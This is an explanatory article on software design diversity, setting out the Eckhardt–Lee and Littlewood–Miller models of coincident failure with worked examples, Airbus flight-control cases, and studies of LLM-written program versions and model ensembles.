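# Forced diversity: the Littlewood–Miller model and the training of deliberately different models

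## Design diversity and the different meanings of independence

Design diversity means building two or more versions of a program to do the same job and running them together, so that a mistake in one need not make the whole system fail. Aircraft manufacturers and railway signalling firms adopted it when software began to take over safety-critical work. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they train several models on one task and combine the answers. In both cases, the protection depends on whether the versions fail on different inputs. The Littlewood–Miller model, published in 1989, uses probability theory to describe when versions built by deliberately different methods will tend to fail on different inputs.

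### Why copies are not enough

Hardware designers have long used redundancy. When a pump wears out, a spare takes over, and the two are unlikely to wear out at the same moment. Software does not wear out, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) attributes all software failures to design faults introduced when someone wrote or changed the program. Design faults here include mistakes in the specification, the code and the compiler. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, so two copies that receive that input will fail together.

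A recent aviation case shows how widely copying can spread one flaw. In October 2025, the nose of an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 dropped briefly without any command. EASA, the European aviation regulator, ordered a fix for a weakness that a software update had introduced into one type of onboard computer. According to Airbus (2025), intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor in the incident. Every aircraft in the affected configuration still needed the fix. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that this meant about 550 of 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States.

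Copies do help with some software faults, because two copies rarely run in exactly the same state. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely in step and tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures arose only in particular temporary states of the operating system, and the second machine was in a different state. The same researchers also cite an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made a program fail and tried again with slightly altered ones. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A fault at the upper end of that range, such as a wrong rule for a whole class of situations, defeats every copy, so protecting against it requires a different program.

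### Demands, failure sets and the chance of failure

The standard example is a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which does nothing until the plant enters a dangerous state and must then shut the reactor down. Littlewood and colleagues describe a system with two channels that do not communicate, each with its own sensors, computer and actuators. Each channel runs its own version of the software, and either can shut the reactor down whatever the other does.

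A *demand* is one complete input, or sequence of inputs, to which the system must respond. For the reactor, a demand is the whole series of temperature, pressure and flow readings taken throughout an emergency, because the program's response also depends on values it stored earlier. The *demand profile* gives the probability of each possible demand in actual use. The *failure set* of a version is the set of all demands on which it fails.

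From these follows the *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, which is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from those met in use. If Q(x) is the probability of demand x and F is the failure set, then

pfd = sum of Q(x) over all x in F.

Suppose a version fails on only three demands, which arise with probabilities 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001. Its pfd is the sum of these, 0.001. If a programmer removes the fault behind the most likely of the three and breaks nothing else, the pfd falls to 0.0004. The program behaves predictably, and the uncertainty comes from not knowing which demand will arise next. The same code can therefore have a quite different pfd in another plant with a different demand profile.

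Nobody can list the failure set of a real program, so engineers have to estimate its pfd by testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers must see about 4,600 demands without a failure, drawn in the proportions found in use, to be 99% confident that the pfd is no worse than 0.001. For 0.0001, the number is 46,000. The software-based protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B had a target of 0.0001, although the regulator later accepted 0.001. By the same arithmetic, a pfd of 0.000001 would take about 4.6 million failure-free demands. Much of the appeal of a second version is that it seems to offer a very small pfd without this much testing.

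The two-channel reactor system is a *1-out-of-2 system*, a pair of versions that fails only when both fail on the same demand. Its failure set is the overlap of the two versions' failure sets. A pair of rather unreliable versions will never fail if their failure sets do not overlap, and pairing two very good versions does not improve reliability if their few failures occur on the same demands.

This design suits a reactor because shutting down is safe even when only one version signals the need for it. Where no such action exists, designers may compare the versions' outputs or use voting. In a *2-out-of-3 system*, the majority of three versions decides the output, so the system fails when at least two of them fail.

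### Three things called diversity

People use "diversity" for differences in how teams develop the versions, in the finished programs, and in when the programs fail. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) call these process, product and failure diversity in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for the British nuclear industry. Only failure diversity protects anyone, and a manager cannot order it. A manager can order two teams to use different programming languages, and anyone can see afterwards that the two programs look different, but only testing or use shows whether they fail on different demands.

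The links from process to product to failure are loose. Littlewood and Strigini imagine two teams that both misunderstand when a loop in the program should stop. One team adds a further stopping condition, which makes its version work on most inputs. The teams made the same mistake, yet their versions mostly fail on different demands. In another of their examples, both versions write past the end of a data structure and overwrite neighbouring variables. One version uses those variables at once and fails, while the other assigns them new values before using them, so the overwriting has no effect. Teams can also make visibly different mistakes that cause failures on the same demands.

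So a list of the differences between two projects is weak evidence about the reliability of the pair. Littlewood and Strigini think most of the usual measures are worth taking where they cost little, but they found no data showing how much any one of them helps. The benefits also may not add up. Once two teams face sufficiently different problems, imposing another difference may not help, and it may push one team into methods it handles badly.

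### Two meanings of "independent"

When Chen and Avizienis proposed building multiple versions in 1977, they asked for "independently developed" ones, meaning that the individuals or teams did not interact during the work. In probability theory the word has a stricter sense. Two versions fail independently if the chance that both fail on a demand is the product of their separate chances:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails).

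It is tempting to slide from the one to the other, and a great deal hangs on it. Take two versions, A and B, each with a pfd of 0.001. If they fail independently, the pair has a pfd of 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, one failure in a million demands instead of one in a thousand. A 2-out-of-3 system made from three such versions would fail about three times in a million, since any of three pairs could bring it down. But the two figures of 0.001 do not settle the pfd of the pair. That depends on how often B fails on the demands where A fails:

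| Share of A's failures on which B fails too | pfd of the pair |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 0.1% (statistical independence) | 0.000001 |
| 10% | 0.0001 |
| All | 0.001 |

Independence is a demanding standard by this measure, because B must fail no more often on the demands where A fails than on demands in general. If B fails on even one in ten of the demands where A fails, the pair fails a hundred times more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict, though still only a tenth as often as a single version.

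Having separate teams develop two versions of a program does not justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail. Under the Eckhardt–Lee model, even versions developed completely separately should tend to fail together, and Knight and Leveson observed this in an experiment with 27 versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that an assessor cannot infer a failure probability of 0.000001 for a pair from 0.001 for each version, and must measure the reliability of the pair itself. A pair can be even more reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, provided that each version handles especially well the situations in which the other tends to fail.

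Separating the teams is hard. They share at least the top-level requirements, and an error there can reach every version. If one team finds a fault in the common specification, the project managers will send a correction to all the teams, so information passes between them indirectly. Separation can also do harm. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

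### Unforced and forced diversity

*Unforced diversity* means the differences that arise only because teams work separately. The hope is that people and their circumstances vary enough for their mistakes to vary too. *Forced diversity* means requiring different versions to use different methods, such as different programming languages, algorithms or ways of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that forced diversity is mathematically closer to the opposite of independence, though discussions often treat it as a more thorough kind of independence. A manager who tells one team to avoid whatever the other is using makes the two developments dependent in order to make their failures less alike. Dictating an algorithm to each team also means writing more into the common specification, and whoever writes it may lead both teams to think the same way and so make similar mistakes.

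The flight controls of the Airbus A320 family are a well-documented industrial case of design diversity. On the A320, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) describe the system from the manufacturer's side in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*. The aircraft has five of these computers, of two types, and any one of them is enough to fly it safely. Thomson-CSF built the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) around the 68010 microprocessor. SFENA and Aerospatiale built the three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) around the 80186, to a different functional specification. Each computer has a control channel and a monitor channel that run different software, and it disconnects itself when the two disagree by more than a set margin. The aircraft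 therefore uses four software packages, although one would be functionally sufficient.

Using different software in the control and monitor channels makes it less likely that one error will send a control surface to a wrong position unnoticed, and the difference between ELAC and SEC makes it less likely that one error will shut down all five computers. Briere and colleagues say the company does not put less effort into software quality because of this dissimilarity. Littlewood and colleagues say the certification of these aircraft did not rely on dissimilarity either.

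Later experience at Airbus shows that separating design teams may not be enough to keep their designs different. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris report in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that as the number of electronics suppliers shrank, two teams choosing parts separately became increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus therefore replaced what the paper calls "random" dissimilarity with a managed kind, in which the teams confer and agree to choose different components.

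Traverse and colleagues also describe two cases from service in which, they say, the difference between computer types kept the system available. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both ELACs stopped working; a batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the full specified temperature range. On an A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases identical units failed together, but the failures began in hardware, so they provide little evidence about whether differently written software avoids the same mistakes.

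### Terms from machine learning

The same questions arise for *trained models*, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters until the outputs fit a collection of examples, the *training data*. The procedure makes random choices, typically the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. The *random seed* is the number that fixes those choices, and a new seed with the same data usually gives a somewhat different model. An *ensemble* is a set of trained models used together on one task, for instance by averaging their outputs or taking a vote. *Target data* come from the setting where people will use the model, and may not resemble the training data. The mismatch matters most when the training data contain a *spurious feature*, a property that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use.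 If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a model can score perfectly on those photographs by recognising the ground, but it will then get a cow on a beach wrong. If every member of an ensemble has learned to rely on the ground, they will all make this mistake together, much as copies of a program would. Training again with a new seed corresponds roughly to unforced diversity, and changing the training procedure so that the models must differ corresponds to forced diversity.

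## Why independently written versions fail on the same inputs: the Eckhardt–Lee model

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why even versions written by completely separate teams should tend to fail on the same demands. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, which was interested in redundant software for life-critical uses like flight control. Their explanation requires only that some demands are harder to get right than others.

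### What the model assumes

Nobody can say exactly which program a project will produce before it starts, so Eckhardt and Lee treat development as a random draw from all possible programs, some likelier than others. A program that solves the wrong problem has practically no chance of being drawn, but a correct program has some chance, as do many programs with only a fault or two. Each program's response to a given demand is fixed.

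The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the probability that a version produced by this process fails on a demand x. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that fail on x. θ(x) can be high even when programmers think the job is simple, because nearly all of them may overlook a special case that x involves. It depends on the process as well as the problem, so better testing or a clearer specification would lower it.

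The two versions are drawn independently, so knowing which program one team wrote gives no information about which program the other wrote. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, calls this the *independent sampling assumption*. He justifies it by requiring the teams to be so isolated that an observer who saw everything inside one team could not tell whether the other existed. Both versions are also drawn from the same distribution, so a single difficulty function θ describes both teams; Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, later relaxed this by letting each version have its own difficulty function. A demand X then arrives at random according to the demand profile, and both versions must respond to it.

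### From a known demand to an unknown one

Suppose first that the demand is known. Each version fails on x with probability θ(x), and the draws are independent, so

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

Multiplying is correct here because, once the demand is known, the failure of one version gives no further information about whether the other fails. This property is called *conditional independence*.

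In use, nobody knows which demand will come next, so the figure that matters is an average over all of them. Writing E[ ] for an average weighted by the demand profile Q(x),

expected pfd of one version = E[θ(X)] = sum of Q(x)θ(x) over all x,

expected pfd of a pair = E[θ(X)²] = sum of Q(x)θ(x)² over all x.

The *variance* of θ(X) measures how widely difficulty varies between demands. It equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Rearranging that definition gives the main result:

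E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)].

The first term on the right is the product of the two versions' expected pfds. The pair's expected pfd is this product plus the variance of difficulty, and because a variance cannot be negative, on average a pair fails at least as often as the product alone would give.

The reason is that a failure carries information about the demand. An engineer who sees one version fail, without knowing what the demand was, should suspect a hard one, and a hard demand is more likely to defeat the other version too. The chance that the second version fails when the first has failed is

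E[θ(X)²] / E[θ(X)] = E[θ(X)] + Var[θ(X)] / E[θ(X)],

which exceeds the second version's ordinary chance of failure, E[θ(X)], whenever difficulty varies at all. The teams have not influenced each other. Their versions fail together because they face the same demand.

Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with coins. Two similar coins are tossed under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second, so each lands tails half the time overall. If the results were independent, both coins would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 0.26, even though neither coin affects the other.

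### Five demands and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues work through an invented example in which the system can receive only five demands. Any team that writes the software will produce one of four programs, numbered 1 to 4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Demand | Q(x) | Programs that fail | θ(x) | Q(x)θ(x) | Q(x)θ(x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.99 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
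| x₂ | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| x₃ | 0.004 | 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| x₄ | 0.0045 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| x₅ | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

The difficulty of x₄, for instance, is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, because programs 1, 2 and 3 all fail on it. Adding up the last two columns gives an expected pfd of 0.0058 for a single version and 0.0037 for a pair. If the two versions failed independently, the expected pfd for a pair would be 0.0058², or about 0.0000336, which is about 110 times lower than 0.0037.

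When the first version fails, the second fails too with probability 0.0037 / 0.0058, or about 0.64. Every program handles x₁, which is the demand 99% of the time, so a failure rules it out. The demand is then x₄ with probability 54% or x₃ with probability 41%, and most programs fail on each of these.

Most of the gap between 0.0037 and 0.0000336 comes from the easy demand, x₁. Without x₁, and with the other four demands in the same proportions, a single version fails 58% of the time. Two versions would then both fail 34% of the time if their failures were independent, and they actually both fail 37% of the time. So the versions look strongly dependent mainly because they all succeed on the same 99% of demands. Real software probably resembles the example in this respect, since any decent program handles nearly all demands correctly.

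### When failures would be independent

The variance is zero only if θ(x) has the same value on every demand that can occur. Eckhardt and Lee prove that versions fail independently on average if and only if this condition holds, and they think it is unlikely to hold in most applications.

Versions fail independently if every demand is equally difficult, however high or low that difficulty is. If every demand had a difficulty of 0.4, the versions would be very unreliable but would still fail independently. Very reliable versions can be far from independent if difficulty varies. If θ is 0.001 everywhere, a pair has an expected pfd of 0.000001, the product of the two versions' expected pfds. If θ is instead 0.1 on demands that make up 1% of use, and zero on the rest, single versions still average 0.001, but the pair's expected pfd rises a hundredfold to 0.0001.

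This affects how to read experiments that compare observed joint failures with an "independent" baseline. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve large language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. They define independence separately for each test, which is the conditional independence that the Eckhardt–Lee model already assumes. However, their baseline uses each program's total number of failures. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, the baseline predicts 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 shared failures, which is right only if all the tests are equally hard.

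Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and analyse ordinary tests and boundary cases separately to reduce the problem. On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem shared significantly more failures than the baseline predicted. But difficulty can still vary within each group of tests, and under the Eckhardt–Lee model that variation alone would produce excess shared failures. The result shows that the programs fail together, but it cannot distinguish uneven difficulty from other causes, such as similar training data. Whatever the cause, majority votes among three programs delivered only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

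### When several versions beat one

A 1-out-of-2 system is still, on average, at least as reliable as a single version, because θ(x) is a probability and so θ(x)² is never larger than θ(x). The two are equally reliable on average only if, on each demand, either all the programs fail or none do. In the five-demand example, adding a second version cuts the expected pfd by 36%, from 0.0058 to 0.0037.

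Majority voting is less safe. A 2-out-of-3 system fails on x with probability

3θ(x)²(1 − θ(x)) + θ(x)³.

On a demand with θ = 0.6, the vote fails with probability 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648, which is 0.048 higher than for a single version. On a demand with θ = 0.4, it fails with probability 0.352, which is 0.048 lower. Voting makes the result that most programs give more likely, even when that result is a failure.

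Eckhardt and Lee use this symmetry to give a sufficient condition for a majority vote among any odd number of versions to be, on average, no worse than one version. For every range of difficulties below one half, such as 0.3 to 0.4, demands in that range must be at least as common in use as demands in its mirror image above one half, in this case 0.6 to 0.7. The condition holds if no demand has a difficulty above 0.5. It is not a necessary condition, so a vote may help even where the condition fails.

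A low average pfd is not enough to satisfy the condition. In the five-demand example, a single version has an expected pfd of only 0.0058, but x₃ and x₄ have difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7. Applying the voting formula to each row gives an expected pfd of about 0.0063 for a 2-out-of-3 system, which is slightly worse. For this population of programs, a pair in which either version can act is therefore a better choice than a majority vote.

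Even where voting helps, varying difficulty reduces the gain. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they chose distributions to illustrate what could happen. In the one they thought most reasonable, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Single versions have an expected pfd of about 0.0002. A vote among five versions lowers it roughly a hundredfold, but if the versions failed independently, it would fall by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five under independence. In another example, seven versions do best and adding more makes the system less reliable, because a majority vote becomes more certain to fail on any input with θ above 0.5 as the number of versions grows.

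In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 AI-written versions of a missile-launch decision program on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Majority voting among three versions still reduced failures, to an average of 131 inputs from 387 for single versions. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one version failed on 10,469 inputs, which is more than half of all single-version failures, and two better versions can outvote it.

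### What a "population of programs" means

The model treats software development as a random draw from a population, which Eckhardt and Lee interpret in two ways. The population can be a real one, made up of programmers who could take on the job, or an imagined one that would result from repeating the project many times. Salako makes the second interpretation more concrete. A program must fit in finite memory, so the population can be every string of zeros and ones up to that size, though nearly all of them have no chance of being produced. Development consists of activities such as writing a specification, coding and debugging, each with an uncertain outcome. The probability of a particular program is the total probability of all the ways development could produce it.

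On this view, "random" describes what people do not know about the outcome. Even an assessor with complete records of a project cannot say which demands the software will fail on. Salako allows the probabilities to be either objective frequencies or one person's degrees of belief. The result holds for beliefs too, so someone who thinks that the two developments were independent and similar, and that some demands are harder than others, cannot consistently expect the versions to fail independently.

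The choice of what to treat as fixed matters more than the choice of population. Suppose both teams work from one specification that contains an error. If the specification is fixed, the error raises θ for the demands it affects, perhaps almost to 1, and the two draws can still be independent. If nobody has yet written the specification, the error is only a possibility, but it would affect both teams. One team's program would then provide information about the other's, so the draws would no longer be independent.

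### Whether anyone can measure difficulty

To estimate θ(x) for even one demand, an engineer would need to run many independently developed versions on it, and a project that pays for two versions has only two samples. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate the variance term for a new development, although methods exist for estimating it in experiments that have already produced many versions.

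AI coding agents have made versions much cheaper to produce. Ron and colleagues tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and tested the 48 versions that passed an initial screening. Each combination contributed only one version, so the 48 are single draws from 48 different processes, and another draw from the same process might fail on different inputs. Forty-eight is also a small sample for finding uncommon mistakes. If θ(x) were 0.06, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 48 independent versions failed on x.

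The expected pfd of a pair is easier to estimate than the whole difficulty function. Estimating it only requires finding the share of demands on which both versions fail, for every pair in the sample, and averaging the results. The estimate applies only to the process that produced the sample, and only if the test inputs occur as often as they would in use. Ron and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly at random, so their failure counts may not match those of a system in service.

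The qualitative result doesn't require knowing θ on any demand. If the versions are drawn independently from the same distribution and some demands are harder than others, multiplying their pfds is too optimistic on average.

### An average and a particular pair

All these figures are averages over the pairs that a process might produce, while a reactor or an aircraft contains one pair. The difference can be large. In the five-demand example, two independent developments lead to the following outcomes:

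| Programs in the pair | Chance of this outcome | pfd of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Program 4 and any other | 0.42 | 0 |
| Program 4 twice | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 with 2 or 3 | 0.12 | 0.0045 |
| Program 1 twice | 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| Both from programs 2 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.0085 |

The average pfd of a pair is 0.0037, but no pair has that value. The most common outcome is a pair that never fails together, and the next most common is a pair that fails together more often than the average single version fails. A pair that never fails together does not contradict the theory. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to getting two heads in two tosses, which does not prove that the coin is biased.

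The expected pfd can therefore guide a decision made before the versions exist, such as whether to pay for a second one. Salako warns against applying it directly to a specified pair. For two known programs, the overlap of their failure sets determines the pair's pfd.

A regulator usually wants to know how likely the system is to meet a required limit, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that this depends on the whole spread of possible pfds. In their hypothetical example, adding a second version only halves the average pfd, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but the limit an assessor could claim with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. Similarly, in the five-demand example, if the required pfd is 0.005 or less, only program 4 meets it alone, so a single development meets it with probability 0.3. A pair meets it with probability 0.63.

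## Forced diversity: the Littlewood–Miller model

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both teams find the same demands hard. A manager who forces diversity hopes the teams will be weak on different demands. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the model to cover this case. In the extended model, a pair built by two different methods can fail less often than independent versions would. It can also fail more often than a pair built by one of those methods alone, even when both methods produce equally reliable single versions.

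### A difficulty function for each methodology

A *methodology* is the set of constraints under which a team develops a version. It may specify the language, the algorithm, the tests or all of these. Littlewood and colleagues explain that each methodology assigns every possible program a probability of being written, which may be zero for some programs. Different methodologies therefore generally have different difficulty functions. Let θA(x) be the probability that a version developed under methodology A fails on demand x, and θB(x) the same for methodology B.

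The model still assumes that the teams work in complete isolation. For a known demand, their chances of failure therefore multiply:

P(both fail on x) = θA(x) × θB(x).

Averaging over the demands met in use gives

expected pfd of a pair = E[θA(X)θB(X)] = sum of Q(x)θA(x)θB(x) over all x.

The *covariance* of two quantities shows whether they tend to be high together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging that definition gives the main result of the model:

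E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The first term on the right is the pfd we would expect if the versions failed independently. When A and B are the same methodology, the covariance is the variance of difficulty, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard under A also tend to be hard under B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if the demands that are hard under A tend to be easy under B.

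Dividing by E[θA] gives the chance that the B version fails on a demand that has already defeated the A version:

E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) / E[θA].

If the covariance is negative, the B version is less likely to fail when the A version has failed than it is on average. An engineer who sees the A version fail should therefore become more confident that the B version will work.

The conditions for independence are also looser than in the Eckhardt–Lee model, where every demand must be equally hard. Salako shows that only one of the two methodologies needs to have the same difficulty on every demand. The covariance can also be zero when both difficulty functions vary, if the variations happen to cancel out. The way teams work doesn't make either condition likely.

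### A pair that does better than independent

Suppose that a reactor's demands fall into two equally likely classes, such as losses of coolant and sudden rises in power. Methodology A is good at the second class and B is good at the first:

| Methodology | Difficulty, class 1 | Difficulty, class 2 | Expected pfd of one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

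If both teams use A or both use B, the pair's expected pfd is (0.09² + 0.01²) / 2 = 0.0041. If one team uses A and the other uses B, it is (0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.09) / 2 = 0.0009. If the versions failed independently, it would be 0.05² = 0.0025, so the covariance for the A–B pair is 0.0009 − 0.0025 = −0.0016.

When an A version fails, there is a 90% chance that the demand came from class 1. A second A version would then fail on that demand with probability 0.082, and a B version with probability 0.018. The B figure is well below its usual 0.05 because B versions do best on class 1.

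The expected pfd of a pair can be zero even when both versions are likely to contain faults. According to *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013), this happens if and only if, on every demand, at least one of the two difficulty functions is zero. In the five-demand example used earlier for the Eckhardt–Lee model, programs 1, 2 and 3 fail only on demands x₂, x₃ and x₄, while program 4 fails only on x₅. If one methodology could produce only the first three programs and the other only program 4, every version would be faulty, but no pair would fail on any demand.

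However, a mixed pair can easily lose its advantage over independent failure. In the two-class example, every demand is hard for either A or B. Suppose instead that the two classes make up only 1% of demands, and that every version handles the other 99% correctly. A single version then has an expected pfd of 0.0005, so independent failures would give the pair 0.00000025. The mixed pair's expected pfd is 0.000009, which is 36 times higher. The covariance is now positive, although A and B complement each other as well as before.

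Adding easy demands scales down the expected pfd of both pairs by the same factor. Two A versions now have an expected pfd of 0.000041, and the mixed pair still fails less than a quarter as often. Real software handles nearly all its demands correctly, so a manager should usually expect positive covariance, but can still gain a good deal from using two methodologies.

An assessor with good evidence of a negative covariance could multiply the two versions' probabilities of failure on demand to get a cautious estimate of the probability that both fail. Littlewood and colleagues think nobody can currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, although one rather contrived experiment did produce a negative correlation.

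The same researchers apply this reasoning to *functional diversity*, in which the two channels work on different principles, for instance one measuring temperature and the other pressure. Different sensors are less likely to break down in the same way at the same time, but the programmers who write the software for them may still find the same emergencies hard to handle. The researchers therefore treat functional diversity as a special kind of forced diversity, and ask for separate evidence before anyone claims that design faults in the two channels rarely coincide.

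### Choosing a program and choosing a demand

The model contains two random choices, one of a program and one of a demand, and *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* points out a precise duality between them. In a table with a row for every possible program and a column for every possible demand, each cell contains a 1 if the program fails on the demand and a 0 if it succeeds. Averaging down a column, with each program weighted by its probability, gives the difficulty of that demand, and averaging along a row, with each demand weighted by its probability, gives the pfd of that program. Swapping the rows and columns therefore turns any result about difficulty into a result about pfds.

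Eckhardt and Lee considered two programs facing one demand. Swapping the roles gives one program facing two demands, each drawn at random. The chance that it fails on both is

(average pfd)² + variance of the pfd between programs.

A failure is therefore evidence that the program is bad as well as that the demand is hard. In the five-demand example, if a program fails on one random demand and nobody repairs it, its chance of failing on the next rises from 0.0058 to about 0.0080.

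The Littlewood–Miller result also has a counterpart, with one methodology and two demand profiles instead of two methodologies and one demand profile. An example is the same program running in two different power plants. Given one demand from each plant, the probability that the program fails on both is the product of its average pfds in the two plants, plus the covariance between those pfds. A failure in one plant makes a failure in the other more likely if programs that do badly in one also tend to do badly in the other.

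### A methodology as a series of decisions

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* treats a methodology as the sequence of outcomes of the decisions made during development, so a methodology can be much narrower than a whole school of programming. The paper finds that making those decisions differently is likely to make the versions behave differently.

Salako adds that the outcome of each stage of development changes the probabilities at later stages. For example, the faults left after debugging depend on the code the programmers first wrote. A manager can decide some outcomes in advance, such as the programming language, and the difficulty function is then an average over everything still undecided.

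We can now compare forcing a difference with leaving it to chance. Suppose that A and B differ only in the programming language, and that each team picks its language by tossing a coin. Both teams then have the same difficulty function, (θA + θB) / 2, so the Eckhardt–Lee model applies. In the two-class example, this difficulty is 0.05 for both classes, and a pair has an expected pfd of 0.0025. Half the time the teams pick different languages, which gives 0.0009, and half the time they pick the same one, which gives 0.0041. Assigning the teams different languages always gives 0.0009.

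Decisions can also interact. Littlewood and colleagues consider two languages and two test methods, which combine into four methodologies. A manager who knows how much the languages differ in their effects, and how much the test methods differ, still can't work out how much any two of the methodologies differ. For instance, one test method might be especially good at catching the mistakes that one language encourages, which would remove the difference the manager wanted.

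### When two methodologies are better than one

Littlewood and colleagues think it reasonable to believe that two teams' difficulty functions will always differ somewhat. They conclude that a pair's expected reliability will always be greater than in the Eckhardt–Lee model, provided the reliability of single versions stays the same, but this follows only under a further condition.

A weaker statement is always true. The square of a difference cannot be negative, so

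0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB],

and therefore

E[θAθB] ≤ (E[θA²] + E[θB²]) / 2.

Salako, who credits Strigini with first stating and proving this inequality, uses it to compare AA, AB and BB, the three pairs that a manager could build from methodologies A and B. The expected pfd of AB is never higher than the average of the other two. If AA and BB have the same expected pfd, which is the *indifference condition*, AB is at least as good as both, and it is strictly better unless A and B have the same difficulty on every demand that can occur.

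Equal reliability of single versions does not satisfy this condition. Consider a third methodology, C, with a difficulty of 0.07 on class 1 and 0.03 on class 2. Its versions have an expected pfd of 0.05, exactly like those of A and B. The possible pairs of A and C are:

| Pair | Calculation | Expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (0.09² + 0.01²) / 2 | 0.0041 |
| AC | (0.09 × 0.07 + 0.01 × 0.03) / 2 | 0.0033 |
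| CC | (0.07² + 0.03²) / 2 | 0.0029 |

AC is better than the average of AA and CC, which is 0.0035, as the inequality requires, but it is worse than CC. Both methodologies are weaker on class 1, and A is weaker there than C, so replacing one of two C versions with an A version makes the pair less reliable. When single versions are equally reliable on average, AA and CC have the same expected pfd only if difficulty varies equally under both methodologies.

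One of the two methodologies makes the better pair on its own. Mixing helps if and only if, once a version from that methodology has failed, a version from the other is less likely to fail than a second version from the same one. When a C version fails, another C version fails with probability 0.058 and an A version with probability 0.066, so a manager should stay with C. Salako proves an equivalent condition by representing each difficulty function as a vector. Mixing helps if the angle between the two vectors is wide enough, given their lengths.

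If methodology A is at least as good as B on every demand, θA(x) is never higher than θB(x). Using A for both versions (AA) is then at least as good as using one of each (AB), and AB is at least as good as BB.

"Indifference" can also describe the manager's state of mind, which Salako distinguishes from a belief that AA and BB are equally reliable. A manager might be equally willing to use either methodology because there is no evidence about which is better, or because the better one costs more. AA and BB may then have quite different expected pfds. The inequality guarantees only that AB's expected pfd is no worse than their average, which is the expected pfd of choosing between AA and BB by coin toss. That is still a reason to mix if the manager has no idea which methodology is better and mixing costs no more.

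Littlewood and Strigini consider a case in which experience has shown that the choice of language has little effect on a program's reliability. They conclude that the manager should use a different language for each version. The example of A and C shows that this evidence is not quite enough to justify mixing languages. The manager must also have some reason to think that a pair written entirely in one language would be about as reliable as a pair written entirely in the other, or at least no reason to think otherwise.

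### Pairing a good methodology with a weak one

Forcing a team to be different can make its work worse. Littlewood and Strigini describe a product with an obviously right design and a standard way of developing it. If the first team uses these, the second team has to use something else, and its version will probably be less reliable. Whether this makes the pair more or less reliable depends on which inputs cause the extra failures.

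Suppose methodology D has a difficulty of 0.01 on class 1, where A is weak, and 0.90 on class 2. A single D version has an expected pfd of 0.455. The mixed pair AD has an expected pfd of (0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90) / 2 = 0.00495, which is worse than AA's 0.0041. Pairing A with D reduces joint failures on class 1, but D fails so often on class 2 that it also fails in many of the few cases where A does.

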